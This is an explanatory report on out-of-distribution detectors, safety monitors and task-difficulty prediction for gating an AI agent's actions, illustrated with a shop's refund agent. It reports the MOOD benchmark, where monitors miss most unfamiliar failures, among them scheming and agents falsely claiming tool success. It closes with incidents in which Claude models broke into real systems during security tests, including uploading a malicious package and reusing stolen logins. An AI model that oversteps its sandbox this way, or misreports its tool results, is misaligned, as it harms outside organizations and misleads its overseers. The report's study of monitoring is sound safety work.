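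*Nearest-neighbour distance* measures how far the new input is from the closest stored example. Measuring to, say, the tenth closest instead prevents one odd example from making a whole region look familiar. Because the method doesn't use averages, it suits records that form separate clusters. If half of a shop's refunds are for about $20 and half for about $900, a $460 refund is at the overall average, so a Mahalanobis distance computed for the whole record would be zero, even though the refund is far from every other one the shop has made.

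None of these formulas depends on whether the past answers were right.

### Turning a score into a gate

The shop also has to choose a threshold. The usual procedure is to set aside some familiar requests, say 300, and sort their scores. If the shop is willing to have a person review 5% of familiar requests, it puts the threshold at the 15th highest score. The agent then acts alone on any new request that scores lower.

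This controls the false-alarm rate only while familiar requests stay the same. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a detector calibrated on training data raised 1.94 times the intended number of false alarms, because ordinary data had drifted since training. At that rate, a shop that planned to review 5% of its familiar requests would review almost 10%.

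Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if novel requests are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are novel, and the detector flags 95% of the novel requests and 20% of the familiar ones. It flags 19 novel requests and 196 familiar ones, so only about 9% of its 215 flags are correct.

Research papers usually summarize a detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random novel input above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The detector in this example would have an AUROC of about 0.96 if both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width. This is a high score, but AUROC doesn't reflect how rare novel requests are.

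With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more novel requests. The table shows results for the same detector under the earlier assumptions that the agent succeeds on 99% of familiar requests and 60% of novel ones, a review costs $10, and an error costs $200.

| Gate | Novel requests caught (of 20) | Total flags | Share of flags that are right | Cost of reviews and errors |
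|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 0 | – | $3,560 |
| 20% false alarms | 19 | 215 | 9% | $3,798 |
| 5% false alarms | 16 | 65 | 25% | $2,832 |
| 1% false alarms | 11 | 21 | 52% | $2,870 |
| Review everything | 20 | 1,000 | 2% | $10,000 |

If the gate's threshold is set to catch 95% of novel requests, the shop loses more with the gate than without it. If the threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the gate cuts the shop's losses by about a fifth, although three-quarters of the requests it flags are not novel.

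### Familiar inputs that fail and unfamiliar ones that succeed

In the table, even a perfect novelty detector would stop fewer than half of the agent's errors. Without a review, about 8 of the 20 novel requests would go wrong, and so would about 10 of the 980 familiar ones.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers have been testing detectors on the wrong task. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and *out-of-model-scope detection* as recognizing inputs outside that set. Swapping in a better model can change whether an input is in scope, but not whether it is out-of-distribution, because that depends only on where the input comes from.

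They also point out that nobody has defined OOD precisely. A network in their study classified 93.7% of small photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness and to 55.2% when they tripled it, but there is no obvious brightness at which the photographs become out of distribution. With data as complex as images, even ordinary test examples almost never lie geometrically between the training examples, so strictly speaking only the training examples are certain to be in distribution.

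To test how much the distinction matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues built 54 scenarios from three image collections, each paired with nine kinds of unfamiliar data, and two network designs. Some of the unfamiliar images showed objects the network had no category for. Others were blurred, brightened or pixelated, or altered deliberately to fool the network. Because they knew where every image came from, the researchers could simulate a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one.

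In most of the scenarios with new kinds of object, this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more in the other scenarios, where it also rejected many correct answers. In the brightness example, the network makes 63 errors per 1,000 original photographs and 448 per 1,000 at triple brightness. Given 1,000 of each, a perfect OOD detector would reject all the brightened photographs, which would stop 88% of the errors but also discard 552 correct answers.

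The 7% comes from tests in which a large share of the images were unfamiliar, so most errors fell on unfamiliar images. It should not be applied to an agent in use. At the shop, where 2% of requests are novel, a perfect detector would miss about 55% of the errors.

The six real detectors in the study also ranked differently when the researchers scored them on catching errors rather than unfamiliar images. One of them, which draws boxes around the features of known examples, was clearly the most cautious on errors but not on unfamiliar images. A team that chose its detector from published out-of-distribution results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

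The study suggests an easy improvement: remove examples the model got wrong from the set that defines what is familiar. With this change, the box-drawing detector caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision. For a refund agent, this would mean comparing new requests only with past successes, since similarity to a failed refund gives little reason to expect success. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies the same principle to simulated airline and retail agents. Its monitor looks for "silent failures", in which the agent misses the customer's goal without any error message, by comparing the network's internal numbers at each turn with those from successful runs only. This monitor works while the agent is acting, so it could stop a refund halfway, whereas a gate uses only the request.

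### Features a network never learned

Guérin and colleagues question whether knowing that an input is unfamiliar is useful. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual scores don't reliably establish even whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier learns only the features that help it separate the classes in its training data. If an unfamiliar input differs from those classes in some other way, its features may look ordinary.

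In their clearest example, the researchers took a network trained to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with 95% accuracy, and gave it photographs of dogs. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without using any features that separate cats from dogs, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

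To measure how common this is, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a simple classifier trained to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. The features came from four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A real detector never gets labelled examples of what it will face, so the oracle should do better than any real detector that uses the same features. It still could not separate the harder sets cleanly. Even with features from a far larger network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC fell more than 5% short of the maximum. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because their oracle is linear and a more flexible classifier might find differences that it misses.

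In a second experiment, the researchers kept only the features most useful for spotting a particular set of unfamiliar images, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the features that worked best for one set made detection worse on others. This is Goodman's question again, since the right measure of similarity depends on how the new case differs from the familiar ones, which nobody knows in advance.

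Scores based on the network's confidence can mislead because a network can have low confidence on a familiar image, for instance one showing two objects that both have a category, and high confidence on an unfamiliar one. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

Some of these failures matter less for a permission gate than they seem to. When a network is unsure about a familiar image, it is more likely to be wrong, so flagging the image is useful even though it is not out of distribution. Failing to flag out-of-distribution data can also be harmless. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model had learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its confidence scores did not distinguish its training data from SNLI, a second collection of sentence pairs.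 But SNLI has the same question and the same three answers, so the model may well have answered most of it correctly, in which case flagging it would have caused needless escalations.

### When detectors do well

Detectors detect large differences much better than small ones. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested several scores on LLaMA, an early family of openly available language models, without further training. The most successful score used the cosine distance between embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Cosine distance* depends only on the angle between two embeddings.

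The AUROC was 0.99 or higher for every model size when the familiar texts were film-review sentences or newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar ones came from unrelated collections. Liu and colleagues then took customers' questions to a bank and treated half of the question types as familiar. In their example, requests to transfer money are familiar and questions about account balances are not. The AUROC fell to between 0.89 and 0.96. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar questions, the smallest model missed 59% of the unfamiliar ones and the largest missed 20%. The laptop refund is like the bank questions because it differs from past refunds in a few details, not in subject.

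Knowing what kind of difference to expect also helps. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with a third category for "anything else" that they filled with cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans into the third category, since they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice. A shop about to start selling abroad could likewise write some foreign requests in advance and use them as examples of "anything else", though this would help little with other kinds of unfamiliar requests.

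Combining scores can also help, since a confidence score and a feature distance sometimes fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues found that adding the two improved detection for some networks on photographs of textures, but gave no clear advantage on two other collections. The same scores can also be used to detect mistakes directly, which is much closer to what a permission gate needs. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts OOD detectors to identify false statements by language models in reasoning tasks, and reports that they are effective without extra training.

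### Adding detectors to safety monitors

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of combined signals. Companies often run a *guard model* beside a language model to flag unsafe conversations. Guard models learn from examples, so they may miss kinds of misbehaviour that the examples don't include. The researchers tested whether an OOD detector could catch some of what a guard model misses.

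Existing guard models have learned from so many examples that failures new to them are hard to find. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded several known kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests monitors on seven sets of these excluded failures, including extreme flattery, scheming and lying about the use of tools. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind.

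The researchers combined the guard model with two detectors. One was Mahalanobis distance, computed on the guard model's features. The other was the *perplexity* of a language model trained on safe conversations, which measures how badly the model predicts a text word by word. The combined score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of the detector's. They chose the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of familiar kinds of misbehaviour, so they never tuned it on the failures in the test.

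| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught, average of seven sets | False claims about tools caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 2.7% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 0.7% | 97.8% |

Adding the detectors improved results by as much as 7 percentage points. In another comparison, a guard model with detectors did at least as well as one 20 times larger without them, so detectors can improve a monitor without the need for a much larger model. Monitors with detectors still missed more than half of the unfamiliar failures.

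The second column matters most for agents. It covers conversations in which the assistant uses a tool that doesn't exist, or reports success after a tool has returned an error, much like the false successes in the tau2-bench runs. Every monitor missed at least 97% of them. Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few telling words hardly change it. The words "gift card" and "shipped abroad" would likewise hardly change the average for a long refund request.

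Flagging whatever is unfamiliar can cause many false alarms, as the Swahili column shows. These were harmless conversations of the familiar kind, translated by machine. With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged nearly all of them, even though its threshold allowed only 1% false alarms on familiar conversations. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set, it flagged 7.6% of the Swahili conversations, and its detection of the seven kinds of failure stayed at 44.8%. A shop could likewise have a person check its first 20 refund requests in Portuguese and then add them to the record. However, none of the MOOD sets contains misbehaviour in Swahili, so the experiment did not test whether the 20 additions would also make harmful Swahili conversations look familiar.

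### Deciding whether a request is in scope

Many companies give an agent a limited job, such as handling refunds, and want it to refuse other requests or pass them to another agent. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, treat recognizing those other requests as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Their detector learns only from in-scope requests and uses the language model's *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

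A sparse autoencoder first describes each layer's activations using a dictionary of about 16,000 features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, such as "business acquisitions". The detector keeps the ten strongest features at each layer. It then counts how often each feature at one layer appears with each feature at the next in the in-scope examples, and turns these counts into probabilities. A new request gets a high score if its pairs of features are improbable on average.

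The researchers tested the method on two models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The last two columns show the share of in-scope texts flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of out-of-scope ones.

| In scope / out of scope | AUROC, smaller model | AUROC, larger model | False alarms, smaller | False alarms, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts / film-review sentences | 0.98 | 0.99 | 11% | 7% |
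| Newsgroup posts / full film reviews | 0.92 | 0.95 | 62% | 34% |
| Some commands to a voice assistant / others | 0.97 | 0.90 | 15% | 32% |
| 150 detailed types of request / anything else | 0.74 | 0.84 | 83% | 48% |

The false-alarm rate in the second row is 62%, despite an AUROC of 0.92. In the last row, the larger model would flag nearly half of all legitimate requests. At the shop, a 48% false-alarm rate would mean reviewing about 490 of every thousand requests to find 19 novel ones.

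Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the poor results in the last row to the dictionary, whose features are too coarse to separate 150 narrow types of request. Their activation method also did worse than an existing method on the easier tests with distant topics, though it did better at telling one category of news from another. The existing method, described by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, compares the probability of a text under a model tuned on in-scope examples with its probability under the original model.

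Some of its mistakes there were reasonable, because the stories belonged to both categories and the labels allowed only one. When business news was in scope and technology news was not, the technology stories that looked most in-scope were mainly about technology companies' earnings. When the categories were reversed, the misleading business stories were about software releases and telephone networks.

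A scope detector helps keep a refund agent away from tax advice. It would also approve the laptop request, because that is a refund request, but it wouldn't check whether the agent can split a refund between a gift card and a bank card.

### Choosing a threshold before anything has gone wrong

To choose the cheapest threshold in its cost table, the shop has to know how many novel requests the detector misses at each setting, and it can't learn that from familiar requests. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a new detector for images, also notes that familiar data are enough to set the rate of false alarms, but that weighing false alarms against misses requires examples of unfamiliar data. The shop's record is especially unhelpful because it consists of 300 successes and no failures.

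In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested whether a varied collection of other problems can stand in for the one that eventually occurs. They used 24 combinations of image collection, network and detector, and nine kinds of threat, such as blurred images or new types of object. For each combination and threat, they chose the detector's threshold using four different sets of data, which made 864 experiments. The sets were familiar images alone, familiar images plus the threat that would appear in the test, familiar images plus the eight other threats, and familiar images plus all nine.

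Thresholds were best when the tuning data included the actual threat and no others. Adding the other eight threats did not help, and someone who didn't know which threat to expect did at least as well by tuning on familiar images alone. The other threats were too varied: some changed the images a lot without causing errors, and others caused errors with changes too small to see, so the scores of right and wrong answers spread out and overlapped. Even when the mixture included the actual threat, the others outweighed it.

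A threshold can also fail because of the measure used to choose it. Dang and colleagues began with F1, a commonly used average of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors caught). In 116 of the 864 experiments, the resulting threshold flagged every input. This happens when errors dominate the tuning data. If 80% of the examples are errors, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. The researchers had more success with a measure that falls to zero if the detector flags every correct answer. Measures of this kind don't include the cost of a review or a wrong refund, so a shop would have to add those itself. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on programs that learn by trial and error. It similarly concludes that, in its harder cases, users should decide before picking a detector whether they care most about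 ranking, false alarms or speed of detection.

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) accept that the next problem may be an "unknown unknown" and adjust detectors using only the network's training data. Their method consistently beat simpler approaches for detectors with many settings and roughly matched them for detectors with few. It makes better use of familiar data, but a shop could not use it to measure how often its own detector misses a novel request.

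The alternative is to correct the threshold while the system is in use. *ASAT* (2025) sends every flagged input to a person, who says whether it is out of distribution, and also sends a random sample of unflagged inputs to find novel ones the detector missed. It then updates the score and the threshold. Updating without human review is risky. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* analyses detectors that update themselves by storing inputs based on their own classifications. Each wrongly stored input makes further mistakes more likely, and in some designs errors jump once contamination passes a critical level.

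Learning from a random sample is slow when novel requests are rare. In the example with 215 flags, the agent handles the other 785 requests alone, and one of them is novel. Checking a random tenth of these would cost the shop about $785 and have a one in ten chance of finding the novel request.

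## Do distances between tasks predict how an agent will do?

A detector of unfamiliar inputs uses only what past tasks looked like. An agent's record also shows which tasks it failed, so a program could learn from the record which differences between tasks affect success. Researchers usually turn each task into a *vector*, a list of numbers that gives the task a position relative to other tasks, and then test whether position predicts results. So far, position predicts results moderately well for new tasks from a familiar collection and poorly for tasks from an unfamiliar one.

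### From whole datasets to single tasks

The first methods of this kind treated an entire dataset, such as photographs of birds labelled by species, as a "task". Task2Vec, which Alessandro Achille and colleagues presented in 2019, runs the photographs through a standard network and retrains only its last layer. It then measures how much the network's answers would change if each internal weight changed slightly. These sensitivities form a vector that represents the dataset, so two datasets are close if they depend on the same parts of the network.

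In 2020, David Alvarez-Melis and Nicolò Fusi proposed a distance based on optimal transport, the theory behind the earth mover's distance. Their distance is the least total movement needed to turn one labelled dataset into another. An example moves further the more its features change, and the more the examples with its new label differ from those with its old one.

Both methods need many labelled examples of the new task, which rules them out for the laptop refund. A text embedding is more practical because it needs only a description of the task. Some routers look up results from the past tasks with the nearest embeddings. The studies below instead use the embedding to estimate how hard the new task is.

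### Separating ability from difficulty

A failed task may have been hard, or the agent may have been weak. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, separates the two. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

An agent's chance of success is the logistic function of its ability minus the task's difficulty. It has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance if its ability is 2 units higher. The shop's agent succeeds on 99% of familiar requests and 60% of unfamiliar ones, so its ability is 4.6 units above the difficulty of familiar requests and 0.4 above that of unfamiliar ones. To issue a $2,000 refund alone, its ability would have to be 5.3 units above the request's difficulty, which corresponds to a 99.5% chance of success.

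A program estimates the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which agents solved which tasks. If only the strongest agents solve a task, the program gives it a high difficulty. The shop can't do this with its own record, because one agent with 300 successes makes every request look equally easy. It would have to pool results from many agents and assume that the same tasks are hard for all of them.

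One agent's results on a task can be very informative about how another agent will do on the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models that had each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times. The models' success rates on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.86. In a simulation with a limited computing budget, one model solved 167 tasks when they were ordered by the other model's success rate and the expected cost, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. Difficulty is harder to estimate when no agent has tried the task.

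### Predicting difficulty on coding tasks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried this on four benchmarks for coding agents. In SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, agents resolve reported problems in real software. In GSO they make programs run faster, and in Terminal-Bench 2.0 they carry out tasks on a computer's command line.

The researchers described each task with two kinds of vector. For the embedding, a language model with 32 billion parameters processed the task together with its reference solution, and the researchers took the model's internal numbers at the last word. For the rubric scores, they had language models grade each task on 15 fixed criteria, such as how complex the fix is and how easily someone could check it. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts a task's difficulty from its vector f:

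predicted difficulty = w · f + b

The weights w determine how much each number in the vector counts. Two tasks a distance d apart can differ in predicted difficulty by at most d times the length of w, so the formula builds in the smoothness assumption behind the Lipschitz bound. It improves on plain distance because the weights are fitted to results, so it can leave out differences between tasks that have never affected success. This partly answers Goodman's question about which respects matter, but only for differences that the record contains.

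The table shows how well the predictions separated successful attempts from failed ones, measured by AUROC. For "new tasks", the formula was fitted to four-fifths of a benchmark's tasks and tested on the rest. For "unseen benchmark", it was fitted to the other three benchmarks. The first column of figures comes from a baseline that uses only each agent's or language model's success rate. The oracle is a model fitted to all the results, including those it predicts, so it shows the best that item response theory could do.

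| Test | Average success only | Embedding | Rubric scores | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, new tasks | 0.718 | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro, new tasks | 0.656 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| GSO, new tasks | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, new tasks | 0.732 | 0.767 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| SWE-bench Pro, unseen benchmark | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
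| GSO, unseen benchmark | 0.637 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

Embeddings closed a little under half of the gap between the baseline and the oracle on SWE-bench Verified, and a little over a quarter on SWE-bench Pro as an unseen benchmark. Ge and colleagues describe their predictions for unseen benchmarks as "a coarse first estimate".

The two rows for SWE-bench Pro allow a fairer comparison because they concern the same benchmark. The embedding score drops by 0.085 when the benchmark is unseen, but so does the baseline, so the embedding's advantage stays at about 0.1. Some of the advantage on the unseen benchmark may come from ranking the language models better, not from information about the tasks. In that case, the baseline ranks models by their raw success rates on other benchmarks, while the formula uses fitted abilities, which account for how hard those benchmarks were.

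The method in the same study can sometimes predict how an agent will do with a different language model before anyone has tested the combination. An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Ge and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each part and added the two. For combinations that did not appear in the data, this reached an AUROC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, close to the oracle's 0.949. The method requires that other agents have used both parts on the same tasks, so it can't handle a newly released model.

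### A high score without any knowledge of tasks

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, warn that AUROC can make a useless difficulty estimate look good. Suppose two agents attempt the same number of tasks, and one succeeds on 80% and the other on 20%. A predictor that treats all tasks as equally hard still gives the stronger agent's runs higher scores. A random success comes from the stronger agent 80% of the time, and a random failure comes from the weaker agent equally often. The predictor therefore scores the success above the failure in 64% of such pairs and ties them in 32%. AUROC counts ties as half, so the predictor's AUROC is 0.80.

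Krsteski and Meyer found the same effect in real data covering 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised this to 0.806, although this predictor cannot distinguish between tasks within a benchmark.

Ge and colleagues' baseline on SWE-bench Verified is a predictor of this type, and it scored 0.718. Their embedding score of 0.824 should therefore be compared with 0.718, not with the 0.5 expected from guessing. They report the baseline, so their result stands, but information about the tasks accounts for about 0.1 of the score.

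To remove both effects, Krsteski and Meyer compared each task only with other tasks from the same benchmark. They measured the rank correlation between predicted difficulty and difficulty fitted from results. This correlation is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Information used | Benchmarks already seen | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
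| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

*Entropy* here measures how uncertain a language model is about each next word in a written attempt to reason through the task. It was the most predictive single kind of information. On unseen benchmarks, embeddings were less predictive than the length of the task description.

Besides computing rank correlations, the researchers counted how often their predictions put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order. A linear model using all the features did so for 68% of pairs on benchmarks it had seen and about 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied a lot between unseen benchmarks, with the standard deviation of the rank correlation almost as large as its average.

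The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Both found that task descriptions contain some information about difficulty and that predictions get worse on a new benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer also set a harder test, since their benchmarks included web navigation, mathematics and office work as well as coding.

Krsteski and Meyer's embeddings were weaker too. They used bge-base-en-v1.5, a text encoder with about 110 million parameters, and did not give it reference solutions. They acknowledge that a stronger encoder might change the result. Ge and colleagues tried 17 language models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters as encoders, and all scored between 0.79 and 0.82 on SWE-bench Verified. Size made little difference in that range, but even the smallest was more than 30 times the size of Krsteski and Meyer's encoder. It is unclear how much of the near-zero result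 on unseen benchmarks is due to the encoder.

Krsteski and Meyer's measure is closer to what a shop with one agent would need for its permission gate, because the shop has no use for a ranking of agents and already knows that it is dealing with refunds.

### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

Even a perfect difficulty estimate leaves some failures unexplained, because an agent can succeed on one run of a task and fail on another. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two repair tasks from the web framework Django, each of which one agent attempted ten times. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 among runs of the same task, because those runs all have the same score.

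This affects how to read published results on predicting failure while an agent is working. In the researchers' data, more than 99.9% of the pairs of runs compared to calculate an AUROC came from different tasks or models. A predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task scored up to 0.945. When the researchers compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model, existing monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. The signal grew stronger later, especially for weaker models.

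A permission gate applied before the agent starts needs only the chance of failure on the task, so this weakness doesn't affect it. A gate meant to stop a refund halfway has to detect a bad run. In the researchers' simulations, which counted computing costs, stopping runs early was worthwhile only once a monitor's score on runs of the same task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. A weaker monitor could be worthwhile if stopping a bad run also prevents a $2,000 loss.

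The study also indicates how well the best possible measure of similarity could predict results, since no past task is more similar to a new one than the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used tau2-bench's customer-service tasks, with about four runs for each agent and task, and predicted each run from the same agent's other runs of the same task. The median AUROC across 18 combinations of agent and type of service was 0.855. Three other runs are a small sample, so a longer record would do better, but even knowing each task's exact failure rate would have given only about 0.95.

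### Similar subjects, different success

A shop might use a simpler idea of closeness and assume an agent that does well on one task in a subject will do well on others. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested something like this on 31 tables of data from fields such as medicine, finance and transport. They gave a language model a row with one column hidden and asked it to predict the hidden value. Hiding different columns produced 316 tasks, several from each table.

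Success varied widely even within one table. For GPT-4o-mini, many tables contained both a column it predicted with an AUROC above 0.9 and one it predicted worse than chance. Only 19% of the variation in its scores was between tables, and the rest was between columns of the same table. Good results on some columns were therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on another, even though the columns described the same people or events.

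Some columns are hard for any method to predict. To allow for this, the researchers divided the model's score by that of a conventional program trained on the correct answers. The share of variation that lay between tables then rose to 53%. The model was relatively skilled in some subjects, but a user needs to know whether it will be right, which also depends on how predictable the answer is. Similarly, an agent may be good at handling refunds and still fail on one that depends on an ambiguous shipping record.

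Asking the model to rate its own skill from a task description was comparatively unreliable. The spread of its predictions was a better guide to its skill, even without correct answers to compare them with. Measuring the spread requires running the model on many cases first, which a shop could do safely by having its agent propose refunds without issuing them.

### Scoring the abilities a task demands

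Another approach is to describe tasks by what they require. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, present ADeLe, a system that scores a task on 18 scales, including attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. A language model assigns each score, from 0 to 5, by following written rubrics. A simple arithmetic problem would score low on quantitative reasoning and an Olympiad proof would score high, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

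The same scales describe models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Each model therefore has a profile of abilities instead of the single ability used in basic item response theory, and this profile can represent an agent that is good at arithmetic but bad at working out what a customer means. Two requests can be much more or less similar in their demands than in their wording.

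Zhou and colleagues scored the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and recorded the results of 15 language models. For each model, they trained a program to predict success from the demand scores and a score for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a program that used embeddings and with a language model trained on the text of the questions. The table gives average AUROCs, weighted toward the more accurate models.

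| Predictor | Questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scores | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the three methods perform similarly. On new benchmarks, the embeddings do slightly worse than guessing, while the demand scores keep much of their predictive power. Each figure is an average of scores computed separately for each model, so differences in ability between models can't inflate it, though differences in difficulty between benchmarks still may.

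This is weak evidence against embeddings in general. Zhou and colleagues used GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, and averaged the vectors of all the words in a question, so the result mostly reflects the question's vocabulary. Ge and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using a large encoder, and found a smaller gap. Rubric scores beat embeddings by 0.03 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.02 on GSO when those benchmarks were unseen. In both studies, scoring what a task requires worked better than embedding its text, but the margins were very different.

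Microsoft's summary says that ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be the paper's AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o, which is not an accuracy and was measured on questions from known tasks. On new benchmarks, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.826.

A permission gate also needs probabilities that are accurate in absolute terms. On new benchmarks, success rates predicted from the demand scores were off by 3.7 percentage points on average, which is better than the 11 to 12 points for the other two methods. But that error is still more than seven times the 0.5% chance of failure allowed for the $2,000 refund.

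Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that predictions for new tasks could become as good as those for known ones if the training questions covered the possible combinations of demands. The current questions provide limited coverage of two abilities that matter for refunds. Only about 300 of them informed the estimates for understanding other people's minds, and few tested how an agent acts over several steps.

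### What the description leaves out

All these methods depend on what goes into the vector. Ge and colleagues measured this by expanding the rubric's input, starting with each task's problem statement and adding the state of the software, the tests the agent's work had to pass and finally the reference solution.

| Information about the task | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
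|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average success only) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| And state of the software | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| And tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| And solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

On Terminal-Bench, almost all the information useful for predicting success was in the problem statement. On GSO, predictions from the statement and the state of the software together were no better than predictions from the agents' average success, and most of the improvement came from the solution. GSO tasks ask the agent to speed up a program, and it is hard to tell from the request how ingenious the speed-up has to be.

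A shop that receives a live request doesn't have the tests and the solution that a benchmark designer has, so its results would be closer to the second and third rows. It does have something like the state of the software in its order history, payment records and refund policy. A gate that embeds only the customer's message would miss this information.

Krsteski and Meyer describe two SWE-bench Verified tasks that their predictor rated nearly identical in difficulty, though agents solved one 72% of the time and the other 9% of the time. An OpenAI audit had flagged the harder task because its description omitted information that agents needed. The audit had discussed the easier one as a case of contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the task or its solution during training. Missing information and memorized answers both change an agent's chance of success without changing how the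 task reads.

### Familiar instructions in an unfamiliar environment

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during "capture the flag" security tests. In these tests, a model has to find a piece of secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the machines connected to the internet.

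In one exercise, a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

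Anthropic had run exercises of this general kind since February 2025, usually with no internet connection and with instructions that said so. It did not test any measure of task similarity on the incidents. We can fairly safely infer that a gate that used only the instructions would have classified these tasks as familiar, because the instructions read like those of an ordinary exercise. The important difference was in the network, so a better embedding of the instructions could not have revealed it.

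Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, before the incidents, the company's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. A gate that compared the whole situation with past tests might have flagged it as new.

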